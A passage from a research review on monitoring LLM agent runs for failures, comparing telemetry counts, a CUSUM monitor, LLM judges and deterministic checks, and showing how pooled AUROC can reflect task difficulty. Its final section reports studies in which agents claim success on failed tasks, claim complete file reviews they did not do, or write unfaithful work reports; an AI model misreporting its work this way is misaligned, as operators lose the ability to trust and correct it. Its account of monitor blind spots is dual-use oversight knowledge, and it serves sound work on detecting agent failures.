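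Cho and colleagues tried such a rule on SWE-agent runs in progress. It raised an alarm when a run kept returning to states it had already visited, and it caught 95.5% of the failures, on average 32% of the way through the run. But 84.3% of all runs failed, compared with 85.9% of flagged runs, so a flagged run was only slightly more likely to fail than the average run. By these figures, the rule also flagged about five in six successful runs. A stricter threshold caught 39% of the failures and flagged about one in ten successful runs, but the alarm came on average 63% of the way through.

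The AUROCs above are pooled over many tasks. When Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) compared only runs of the same task in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, a rebuilt version of the predictor barely beat chance early in a run.

### Counting calls, steps and errors

A simpler approach is to summarize the whole trace in a few numbers. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, did this for two systems in which several agents delegate work to each other. One system answers questions about the stock market, and the other researches and writes documents. OpenTelemetry recorded the runs, from which the team extracted 16 features in five groups:

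- the numbers of tokens in and out;
- the duration of model calls and of the whole run;
- the path, including the total number of steps, the number of distinct steps, and how many agents and tools the run called;
- the prompts and intermediate inputs and outputs, including their length and similarity;
- the models and tool versions used.

The fourth group draws on text, so the detectors are not purely structured, but the path features mattered most.

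On the stock-market runs, boosted trees trained on labelled examples classified 98% correctly. They caught 425 of 438 anomalies in the test set and raised only one false alarm among about 270 normal runs. On the writing system, they were right 95% of the time. SVDD, a method that learns a boundary around normal runs and flags whatever falls outside it, reached 96% and 90% without having seen an anomaly in training. (The paper gives the size of the stock-market dataset as 4,275 runs, but its class counts add up to 4,725, which also fits the test results.)

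These scores are the highest in this part of the literature, in large part because of how the runs were labeled. Pathak and colleagues called a run anomalous if it left the path an expert expected, contained a recorded error, or called any agent or tool more than once. A classifier given the total and distinct step counts can detect a repeated call by comparing them. Models that predict Sepsis-3 have a similar advantage when their inputs include the laboratory values used to define it.

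The labels also don't depend on whether the final answer was right, so a run that searched the web twice counted as an anomaly even if it answered correctly, and a wrong answer counted as normal if the run followed the expected path. The results do show that simple counts can find detours, repetitions and errors very reliably. The few anomalies the detectors missed were mostly short runs that left the expected path without looping or hitting an error.

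Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used a stricter test. They ran an agent on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, and counted a run as failed if the shop's or airline's database ended in the wrong state. Of 660 runs, 596 failed. The AUROC for detecting failure was 0.716 using the number of steps, 0.670 using a detector for repeated behaviour, and 0.640 using transcript length. On a set of 165 runs, checking whether any tool had returned an error gave an AUROC of 0.684.

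These scores are all far below those Pathak and colleagues report. About 89% of the failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped too early, often by transferring the customer to a human. An agent can stop early without looping or triggering an error. Even the step count was unreliable, with an AUROC of 0.769 on airline tasks and 0.585 on retail tasks.

Reading the text did not help in this experiment. Naagarajan and Streif used a small model that converts sentences to numbers to measure how far the agent's messages were from those in successful runs, and got an AUROC of 0.551. An untrained judge, the open model Mistral-24B, called 99% of the runs failures, and ranking the runs by its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.433. The distance measure had scored 0.805 on runs in which GPT-4o played the customer, so its performance depended heavily on which model wrote the customer's messages. In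 this experiment, the agent model's internal activations predicted failure better than text or telemetry (0.787), but they are unavailable to anyone who rents a closed model.

### A monitor that has seen only healthy runs

Operators often have plenty of successful runs and few labelled failures. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, therefore trains a monitor on healthy runs alone. It takes less than a millisecond per step and works as follows:

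1. It records each step in three channels. The first turns the text of the step, including what the tool returned, into 32 numbers based on its three-character sequences. The second summarizes how improbable the agent's model found its own tokens. The third contains the type of action, the time taken, the length of the output and an error flag.
2. For each channel, a small network fitted to healthy runs predicts the next step's numbers.
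3. The gap between the prediction and the actual step, measured against the usual gap in healthy runs, is the surprise.
4. Each channel adds up its surprise over time.
5. The monitor raises an alarm when the highest of the three totals crosses a threshold, which Dubey sets so that about 5% of healthy validation runs would cross it.

Because of the first channel, the monitor does not rely purely on structured data. But it doesn't read the text in the ordinary sense, since "refund issued" and "no refund issued" produce similar numbers.

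Step 4 uses a method from industrial quality control called CUSUM:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − κ)

Here z(t) is the standardized surprise of the current step, and κ is an allowance subtracted at each step. Suppose κ is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 3.5. A single odd step with a surprise of 2.5 raises the total from 0 to 2, and a few ordinary steps with a surprise of zero bring it back down. If the agent gets stuck and every step has a surprise of 1.5, the total rises to 1, 2, 3 and 4, setting off the alarm at the fourth step.

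Dubey tested the monitor on live agents with real tools, using three open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In most tests, Dubey injected the faults to know when the failure occurred.

| Injected failure | Share of cases detected |
|---|---|
| Agent loops | 48–100% across corpora |
| Tool errors pile up | 17–100%, and at least 55% on seven of nine corpora |
| Agent abruptly changes its goal | 66–86% on four of five corpora |
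| Tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
| Tool returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

Leaving out the token probabilities did not change the AUROC, which is consistent with AgentStop's weak performance in the FailFast test. The text channel's contribution is less clear.

The monitor missed much of the wrong content because the agent often carries on as usual after receiving it. Dubey added a fourth channel that examines tool results more closely, for example by testing whether the data are well formed and whether a retrieved document shares words with the query. Across ten datasets, this raised detection of content failures from 27% to 58%. The channel can't catch a wrong but plausible value, such as a price of £42 instead of £24, because nothing in the record contradicts it. The monitor also missed goals that shifted slowly, since each step was still predictable from the one before.

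The same divide appears in ATBench, a benchmark that Dubey did not build. The monitor caught 51% of the cases in which an agent acted beyond its authority, but only 4% of those in which it gave inaccurate information.

The monitor also needs time, because it accumulates surprise slowly. On AFTraj-2K, another outside benchmark, it had a decent AUROC of 0.745, but with a 5% false-alarm budget it caught 4.8% of the failures, about as many as random flagging would. In 61% of the failures, the run ended within three steps of going wrong.

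### Natural failures and new models

Injected faults may be easier to detect than the mistakes agents make on their own. To collect natural failures, Dubey ran 30 tasks with the agent's model on a more random setting. Eleven runs failed. In seven the agent stopped without an answer, in three it made up a count, and in one it added content its sources did not support. The monitor caught one of the three invented counts. Its AUROC over the whole set was between 0.31 and 0.42, so it tended to rate healthy runs as more suspicious than failed ones. Even after Dubey refitted it to healthy runs with the same random setting, it raised false alarms on 36% of them.

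Eleven failures are too few for a firm estimate, but the result is a reason not to treat the injected-fault table as a forecast of performance in production. A five-line program that checked only whether the last step was empty or a bare tool call caught all seven silent stops and raised no false alarms.

The monitor also has to be refitted for each deployment. Dubey fitted it to runs by a Qwen model, then applied it to a Llama model with the same tasks and tools. The AUROC was 0.527, and the monitor flagged 75% of the healthy runs. Refitted to healthy Llama runs, it reached 0.885. Refitting takes under two seconds, but it requires enough runs known to be healthy, and any change of model, tools or settings may make the old runs useless. Refitting also doesn't guarantee good performance, since Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the monitor close to chance through the first thirty steps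 of another set of coding runs.

The state-machine features transferred between models more easily. On τ²-Bench, classifiers trained on one model's runs had an average AUROC of 0.79 on another model's runs, compared with 0.88 on the same model's. Cho and colleagues think the tools and tasks determine the usual order of actions more than the model does. But all four models attempted the same tasks, so a classifier that had learned which tasks are hard would also transfer well.

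### Where the monitor and an LLM judge differ

Dubey also had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge a labelled sample of 161 prompts. The model caught 55% of the failures and wrongly flagged 5% of the healthy cases. It recognized all 21 abrupt changes of goal but only 18% of the cases in which corrupted content had reached the agent. The monitor caught every case of corrupted content on the same corpus.

A judge can easily spot an agent that has switched to another task by comparing the agent's actions with the user's request. But it can mistake corrupted content for an ordinary tool result if it lacks information about what the tool normally returns, which the monitor has learned. The judge and the monitor therefore complement each other, although the monitor also caught most goal changes. A stronger judge might narrow the gap, since the largest models did much better in the StopLoss test.

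One way to combine the monitor and the judge is to consult the judge only when the monitor's prediction is uncertain, as COMPOSER-LLM does with clinical notes. Dubey simulated this with artificial telemetry. When the simulated judge caught 90% of failures, the combination kept 82% of the detections the judge would have made by reading every step. With the real judge's error rates, it kept 43% and used about 6% of the judge calls.

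### Checks that recompute the answer

All the monitors so far estimate whether a run resembles past failures or departs from past successes. Dubey also wrote deterministic checks, short programs that test a run against a fixed rule and need no training data or alarm threshold. A totals check recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the tool results the run received. A coverage check tests whether the agent made every call the task requires. The table compares these checks with the monitor on the same runs.

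| Runs | Failures caught by totals check | With coverage check added | False alarms from checks | Failures caught by monitor | False alarms from monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal setting | 60% | 96% | 0 of 63 | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| More random setting | 65% | 96% | 0 of 38 | 40% | 6 of 38 (16%) |

On the normal setting, the totals check caught only slightly more failures than the monitor, and the two differed mainly in false alarms. The coverage check then added 36 points, so most of the remaining failures involved a call the agent had skipped.

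Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures from the normal setting, which gave them an advantage there. On 120 later runs with new tasks and unchanged checks, the totals check caught 54% of the failures and the two checks together caught 93%, with no false alarms among 64 healthy runs. Across both sets, there were no false alarms in 127 healthy runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be a little over 2%. Without adjustment, the checks also caught all 110 failures on a Llama model and flagged none of the ten successes.

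A third check tests whether each tool result has a form the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, and it caught 46% of the corrupted content and 44% of the loops, nearly always within a step of the fault. The other two checks need the finished answer or the complete list of calls, so they detect failures too late to end a failing run early. They can still stop a wrong answer from reaching the user.

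Dubey used the alarms to repair runs by resuming them from the agent's last fact-gathering step. Retrying alone fixed 16% of the failures. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving it the right figure, fixed 45%. Over all 120 tasks, the success rate rose from 52% to 73%.

None of these checks relies on the agent's explanations. The totals check reads one number from the answer, but only to test it against the contents of the tool results. An operator who wants such checks must switch on the opt-in fields that record those contents.

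### What a check needs in order to exist

The kettle run would have passed all three of Dubey's checks. The £40 refund matched the payment system's record, the agent made the calls for cancelling and refunding an order, and every tool result had a normal form. Catching the mistake would have required a rule that the agent may recall only the most recent order, and someone would have had to think of that rule before this customer wrote in. *VReAct* (2026), a proposal for building verification into agents, states that a deterministic check gives the same result every time but passes any error its rule does not cover.

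Rules are easiest to write for repetitive work with a definite result, such as adding up invoices, and harder to write for open-ended requests, which may have many good answers and no list of required calls.

A check may also need access to the system that the agent changed. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automated checks with human graders on 120 desktop software tasks. Programs that inspected the application's state after the run agreed with the graders on 113 tasks. An LLM judge that read the agent's reasoning and actions and looked at screenshots agreed on 95. Some wrong results looked right on the screen, and the judge often saw only part of the relevant window.

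Many tasks need their own rules, so it would help if language models could write the checks. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write checking programs for 222 tasks, then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. Used as monitors, even the programs with the highest acceptance rate for valid solutions would have raised false alarms on almost a third of successful runs.

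In one banking task, the model left a query that only reads a customer's past disputes off the generated check's list of permitted tools. The check rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that query. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of the wrong rejections came from checks that rejected every solution to their task, so trying a new check on one run known to be correct would expose most of the bad checks.

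People also make mistakes when they write checks. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from published benchmarks and discarded 45 because of faults in the benchmarks' grading. For 35 of these, all from TerminalBench, the grading program counted skipped tests as passed. PrefixGuard and EarlyEval were both tested on TerminalBench, so some runs that their evaluations treated as successes may have been failures.

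## Do failure predictors detect a failing run or only a hard task?

Early in a run, failure predictors mostly detect a hard task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether several predictors could tell failed runs from successful runs of the same task by the same model. Early in the run, the predictors scored only about 0.50 to 0.55, although they did better on runs of many tasks mixed together. Text and telemetry monitors both have this problem, but text reveals more about the task, so some of its advantage over tool codes and step counts may come from detecting hard tasks rather than failing runs.

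### Two tasks and twenty runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two bug reports from Django, an open-source web framework. The same agent attempted to fix each bug ten times and succeeded on nine attempts at the first and one at the second. A predictor that uses no data from the runs could assign a failure risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the first bug and 0.9 to every attempt at the second.

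The 20 runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair, the tasks are reversed and the predictor ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 18, both runs come from the same task and have the same score, so each pair counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90. Within either task it is 0.50, because every pair is a tie.

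The first figure is the pooled AUROC and the second is the within-task AUROC. They are related by

A_pool = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross

A_within is the AUROC over pairs from the same task and model, and A_cross is the AUROC over all other pairs. The weight w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and model. If F and S are the numbers of failures and successes for one combination of task and model, then

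w = (sum of F × S over all combinations) / (all failures × all successes)

In the Django example, w is 18/100 and A_cross is 81/82, or 0.99, so the formula gives 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.99 = 0.90.

As the number of tasks grows, w shrinks quickly, because same-task pairs increase in proportion to the number of tasks while all pairs increase with the square of that number. A benchmark of 500 tasks, half like the first Django task and half like the second, would have 4,500 same-task pairs among 6.25 million, so w would be 0.0007. A real set of runs with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each has almost exactly the same w. If a monitor went from guessing to ranking runs perfectly within every task, and A_cross stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by about 0.0003.

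A monitor that recognized every failing run would have a pooled AUROC of 1.0, because it would also rank those runs above the successful runs of other tasks. But a high A_cross can come from recognizing either failing runs or hard tasks, and the pooled score doesn't distinguish between them. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) adds that if researchers run each task only once, w is zero and they can't separate the two. The runs behind EarlyEval's main results are close to this case, with 7,805 runs by 16 models on 500 tasks, or about one run per model and task.

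Sepsis models can have the same weakness if they rank sick patients above well ones but miss when a patient gets worse. A model that knows only age and existing illnesses will correctly rank an 80-year-old on chemotherapy above a 25-year-old with a broken wrist, but that ranking will stay the same all week. A nurse deciding whether to call a doctor tonight needs to know whether the older patient is worse than this morning. Because a patient's illness can't be rerun like an agent's task, the closest test would compare the hours before a patient's deterioration with the same patient's stable hours.

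### Re-testing the predictors within tasks

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used public collections in which the same model attempted the same task several times.

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Runs that failed | Same-task pairs (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, coding | 80,036 | 3,591 | Three Llama 3 models | 83% | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench, coding | 67,074 | 6,306 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 52% | 0.003% |
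| LiveClawBench, assistant work in ten domains | 6,834 | 134 | 17 models | 58% | 0.009% |
| Latent Programming Horizons, coding | 5,000 per model | 500 | Laguna-XS.2, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | not reported | 0.068% (Laguna) |

The within-task score includes only combinations with at least one success and one failure, which make up between 22% and 41% of the total. The results therefore don't cover tasks that a model always solves or always fails.

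For comparison, the team built a difficulty oracle, which scores each run by how often the model failed its other attempts at the same task. Without using any data from the run itself, it reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.974 on SWE-rebench. On the retail and telecom tasks of τ²-Bench, an oracle of this kind scored between 0.75 and 0.90, depending on the model and the setup. Cho and colleagues reported 0.78 on the retail tasks and 0.94 on the telecom tasks, using complete runs.

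An operator has no such history for a new task, but information that is easier to get can also predict failure. On LiveClawBench, a predictor using the difficulty tier and subject area that the benchmark's makers had assigned to each task scored 0.826, which was 0.13 better than one that used data from the run.

The next table compares pooled and within-task scores. The behavioural features include message lengths, repetition, the variety of tools and signs of errors.

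| Predictor | Runs | Seen so far | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty oracle | SWE-agent | Nothing | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Bug report and repository name | SWE-agent | Nothing | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Behavioural features | SWE-agent | 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Behavioural features | SWE-agent | 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Behavioural features | SWE-agent | 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
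| Behavioural features | SWE-rebench | 2 to 20 turns | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| State machine (Cho) | SWE-agent | 1 turn | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| EarlyEval | SWE-rebench | Nothing | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
| EarlyEval | SWE-rebench | Whole run | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |
| Healthy-run monitor (Dubey) | SWE-rebench | More than 30 steps | 0.58–0.60 | 0.55–0.57 |

The state machine is a reconstruction because the original code was unavailable. It seems faithful, since it scored 0.806 on complete runs, compared with the published 0.799.

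EarlyEval's pooled score reached 0.72 before the agent acted, and using the entire run added only about 0.05. Over the first five steps of a run, the within-task score stayed between 0.45 and 0.52. Knowing which tasks are hard is a reasonable way to estimate benchmark scores, which is EarlyEval's purpose, but it doesn't help decide whether to interrupt a particular run.

Dubey's monitor, by contrast, had a pooled score of only 0.44 to 0.55 through the first thirty steps, and later its two scores were nearly equal. It trains only on healthy runs and has no data on which tasks tend to fail, which probably explains why task difficulty raises its scores so little.

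The team also tested whether a model's internal activations could predict a failure before it showed in the model's behaviour. Within tasks, simple classifiers trained on the activations averaged 0.509 for the Qwen model and 0.513 for Laguna over the first ten turns. The Laguna test was large enough to rule out a score of about 0.55 or more, but not a weak signal such as 0.53.

### How a checkpoint can give away the ending

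Researchers often test early warning after a set percentage of the run. Cho and colleagues reported that features from the first half of a SWE-agent run gave 92% of the AUROC that features from the complete run gave. But nobody knows where the halfway point is until the run has ended.

A predictor tested at the 25% mark of each run can infer the run's total length from the number of turns so far, and long runs fail more often. If a failed run lasts 100 turns and a successful one lasts 20, the predictor gets 25 turns of the first and 5 of the second. In live use, both runs would be at turn 5, so the turn count would not distinguish them.

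Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' reconstructed state machine scored 0.630 at the 25% mark, but only 0.566 at a fixed turn that gave it a similar amount of the run. Finding the 25% mark requires knowing the run's final length, which scored 0.614 by itself, so most of the apparent early signal may have come from length.

Measuring progress as a percentage does not leak a run's final length if the total is known in advance. FailFast uses the percentage of a fixed 100-step limit, which any live monitor can calculate. Some results do not depend on this leak even when the percentage is of the final length. In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, a July 2026 study of how a model's internal states move while it answers a question, predictors scored 0.77 to 0.88 after 20% of the response and 0.80 to 0.88 after a fixed 64 tokens, so length explains little of the result. But the study used only three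 answers per question, so the scores could still reflect question difficulty.

Fixed checkpoints also change the sample, because short runs end before the later checkpoints. In David's *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), the sample shrank from 1,500 answers after four tokens to 566 after 512, and mostly hard questions remained. A predictor can then seem to get better or worse when only the mix of questions has changed.

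### Later in the run, and with weaker agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also scored only the 63,657 SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns. The within-task score on these runs rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so dropouts don't explain the rise. Training a predictor to rank runs of the same task helped only slightly, with a score of 0.547 after five turns. There may be little to detect early on, because an agent that has read two files and not yet changed anything may still succeed or fail.

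The signal was also stronger for weaker models. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose (a correlation of −0.66). It was 0.83 for the weakest model, and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. These individual figures are rough, because LiveClawBench has only about 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 60 per model. But the Llama 3 models show the same trend, with an AUROC after ten turns of 0.636 for the smallest and 0.569 for the largest.

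If the trend holds, monitors tested on older or smaller agents will do worse on the agents companies now deploy. A weak agent may get stuck in a visible loop, while a strong one is more likely to finish smoothly but make a subtle mistake, like the agent that recalled the wrong kettle.

### Text gives away the task

The difficulty of a bug can be partly predicted from the wording of its report. Ge and colleagues, as cited by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, predicted success on unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks from the problem statement alone, with an AUROC of 0.786. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' own simpler predictor, which used the words of the report and the repository's name, reached about 0.6 on other collections. File names and error messages in the transcript provide more clues about difficulty, as in the PrefixGuard test, while tool names provide few. When runs from different tasks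 are pooled, a text-based predictor can therefore beat a telemetry-based one even if neither detects anything wrong with the run.

Telemetry can also reflect the task rather than whether the run is failing. On the Laguna runs, a baseline that used only the number of tokens and turns so far had a higher pooled score than the classifier with access to the model's activations, but its within-task score was 0.50. One likely reason is that the token count includes the task description, so it reveals something about the task.

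Of the text monitors in the earlier comparisons, FailFast comes closest to controlling for difficulty. Wang and colleagues trained it partly on pairs of runs from the same task at a similar stage, one successful and one failed, and rewarded it for ranking them correctly. A monitor can't do that by recognizing the task. But the ranking had only a quarter of the weight of the main part of training, which rewarded predicting the outcome of any run, and judging the task's difficulty helps with that prediction.

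The published results can't show whether FailFast learned to detect failing runs or hard tasks, because its recall is pooled over 100 test tasks. A monitor can achieve high recall at a fixed false-positive budget from task difficulty alone, just as it can achieve a high AUROC. In the Django example, a monitor that flags every attempt at the harder task catches nine of the ten failures and wrongly flags one of the ten successes. That is 90% recall at a 10% budget, using no information from the runs themselves. FailFast could likewise estimate the difficulty of a new task from the bug report, and it kept most of its recall without the recent steps. Wang and colleagues have five attempts at each test task, so they could calculate a within-task score without any new runs.

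The other monitors were tested with weaker controls for task difficulty. The training data for both PrefixGuard and EarlyEval included the tasks they were tested on. StopLoss left out the task description and compared runs of similar cost, but the commands and output can still reflect how hard a task is. When Shi and colleagues removed the task description from EarlyEval's input, its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5%. This is weak evidence that its predictions didn't depend on difficulty, because the remaining features included the repository and a difficulty rating.

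No published test compares how well text and telemetry predict failure among agent runs of the same task. The re-test doesn't separate the two, because its behavioural predictor combines counts with the words of the messages.

Text should have an early advantage when the cause of a failure is already in the record. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, had agents answer questions with a search tool that sometimes returned the wrong pages. A status code would have shown a successful search whether or not the pages were right. After the first search, a simple classifier predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.80 for one model and 0.85 for another, using features that included how many words the question, the query and the returned page had in common.

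The same questions appeared with good and bad search results, so difficulty alone can't account for the scores. But this wasn't a within-task test, and the faults were artificial and often obvious. Without the most obvious cases, where the tool returned shuffled paragraphs, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.76.

### The same effect in reasoning traces

Language models that answer a question without tools often write out their reasoning first, and researchers have tried to predict from the early part whether the answer will be right. Published scores range from 0.79 to 0.95, but Bulut showed that a predictor can reach this range using only how hard the problem is for the model. On 192,315 answers by the model DeepSeek-R1, scoring each answer by whether the model's other attempts at the same problem were correct gave an AUROC of 0.873, even though most problems had only one other attempt.

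Bulut then rebuilt one of the published predictors, David's, which uses a model's internal state after four tokens, and tested it on 128 mathematics problems with 256 answers each. Pooled across problems, the AUROC was 0.849, close to the 0.84 that David reported. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers to compare, it was 0.496, or about chance. The pooled score also fell as the model wrote more, to about 0.55 by the 32nd token. Bulut attributes this to the early internal state still carrying information about the question, including its difficulty, which fades as the model writes.

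In three of the 22 problems, a predictor fitted to each problem did distinguish failed attempts from successful ones, scoring 0.78 to 0.92. In two of them, the wrong answers were one-sixth to one-quarter as long as the right ones because the model did almost no reasoning. These three problems accounted for only 84 of 2,178 failures, so a monitor relying on such differences between attempts would miss nearly all the others.

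Bulut also measured how much early internal signals improve prediction on new problems. A baseline using only the question and the identity of the answering model scored 0.83, and adding the signals raised this to 0.85. The interval around the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

Other researchers have found similar gaps. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested whether a model's confidence in its tokens predicts a correct answer. One of its measures had an AUROC of 0.80 when comparing answers to different questions, but only 0.58 when comparing answers to the same question. The AUROC was higher for different questions in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also reports a sharp drop when comparing answers to the same question.

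*ReasonOps* (2026) divides a reasoning trace into segments and labels each with the kind of operation it performs. Among traces of the same problem, a classifier that saw only the sequence of labels predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.70. The model that wrote the traces scored 0.51 when it judged its own answers from the full text, mostly because it was confident in both right and wrong ones. So a structured record can predict correctness better than full text when difficulty is fixed. But only the classifier had been trained on labelled examples, and software had to read the text to produce the operation labels. Both also judged completed traces, so the study tested detection rather than early warning.

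### How good a monitor must be to stop runs early

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether a weak signal is still worth acting on by replaying recorded runs with a fixed token budget and counting how many different tasks the agent solved. One strategy was to stop runs that looked likely to fail. Another was to choose which tasks to attempt, starting with those that needed few tokens and that a different model had often solved.

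Choosing tasks helped a lot when tokens were scarce. With two million tokens, the Qwen model solved 162 tasks this way, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn. Using the state-machine monitor to stop Laguna runs after five turns led to 17 to 49 fewer solved tasks than choosing tasks did. Combining the two methods was no better than choosing alone.

The team then simulated monitors of known quality. Adding a monitor to the task-choosing strategy helped only when its within-task AUROC was about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, or 0.93 with five million. Real monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55 at that stage. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. Monitors probably help so little because the strategy already favours easy tasks, which leaves few failures to stop, while each false alarm stops a run that would have succeeded. Wang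 and colleagues had the same problem when they restarted flagged runs from scratch.

The thresholds of 0.84 and 0.93 apply to an operator who wants to solve as many tasks as possible and can skip the hard ones. A shop can't skip a customer whose request is difficult, and it may care more about preventing a wrong refund than about saving tokens. It could also respond to an alarm by asking a person to check the next action, which is far less disruptive than abandoning the run. A weaker monitor could still be useful to such a shop. FailFast also raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, and the within-task signal may be stronger after that point than it is in this simulation.

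## What changes when the agent writes its own record?

An agent that writes "the duplicate is cancelled" is describing its own work, so a mistake in the work can also make the description wrong. In the kettle run, the agent misread the order list once, and that error caused both the wrong recall and the false message to the customer. Clinicians' suspicions and billing rules influence clinical notes, but a note such as "hardly passing urine" comes from a trained nurse rather than from the patient whose condition a model has to predict.

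It helps to separate the agent's reports and working reasoning in a transcript from the tool output, which other software writes. Reports are messages to people, such as the agent's closing message and summary. Working reasoning is the text the model writes leading up to its next action.

### How often the reports are wrong

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often failed runs end in a claim of success. The larger of its two datasets contains 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-Bench by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In 1,730 of these runs, the database ended in the wrong state. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the last message. A run that ended with a message such as "Your refund has been processed" counted as a false success, and one that ended with a message such as "I'm transferring you to a human agent" counted as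 an honest failure. False successes made up 36% of the failures and honest failures 44%, while the rest had both kinds of wording or neither. A manual check of 200 cases agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time.

False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. They made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. Independent checking may discourage false claims, but 15 false successes in one domain are too little evidence to be sure.

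The other dataset comes from AppWorld, where coding agents operate personal apps for email, payments and music. These agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a status, the agent had written "success". This figure excludes 3,120 runs that stopped without a status, and the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

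*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) gave the same 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark to two agents that operate a desktop computer. One is a pipeline built on the model Qwen3.7-plus, and the other is a much weaker open model.

| | Qwen3.7-plus agent | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 (80.3%) | 113 (31.3%) |
| Runs ending in a claim of success | 331 | 214 |
| Claims that were right | 80.7% | 44.9% |
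| Runs ending in a declaration of failure | 0 | 142 |

The stronger agent failed 71 times. It claimed success in 64 of those runs, ran out of steps in six, and hit the provider's content filter in one. It had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 model calls. It solved 80.3% of all tasks and 80.7% of those it claimed to have solved, so an operator who read the claim learned almost nothing about whether the run had succeeded.

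Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater capability improved the agent's work and removed its willingness to report trouble. The contrast may be less stark, because the weaker agent did not claim success in 147 runs, and the same number of runs reached the 100-step limit. Nearly all its 142 declarations of failure therefore seem to have come when it had no steps left. In the stronger pipeline, the same model also judged in a separate stage whether each task was possible. It correctly refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks there, so it could evidently recognize an impossible task when that was all it had to judge.

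A report can also misstate how much work the agent did, regardless of the result's quality. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to audit a billing service's code. A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the tool output. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% claimed to be complete and another 27.5% didn't mention the gap. The combined share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding after simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates are not typical.

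The files also contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, at 77%, partly because many of the admissions came from the task with the hardest defects. An admitted gap is therefore a good reason to check the files again, and a claim of full review does not make that check unnecessary.

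The best figures for ordinary use come from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. Few of the claims they describe are entirely made up. In one case, the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. The false part of a report like this is hard to spot because so much of the reported progress is real.

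Agents' reports are much more reliable when a single tool fails visibly. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which the transcript already contained a failed tool call, such as a missing attachment. The models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses, but these claims were concentrated in prompts that pressed for them. Among the first three models tested, the rate was 85% when the user demanded one of a fixed set of answers and close to zero when the request was neutral. False reports in long runs may therefore come less from ignoring obvious errors than from failures that produce no obvious error or that occurred many steps earlier.

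### How closing language sways LLM judges

Advani asked five LLM judges whether the agent had completed its task in about 300 sampled τ²-Bench runs. Some versions of the test removed part of the text. The table gives the AUROC for telling false successes from true ones.

| Judge | Whole run | Without the closing message | Only user requests and tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
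| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
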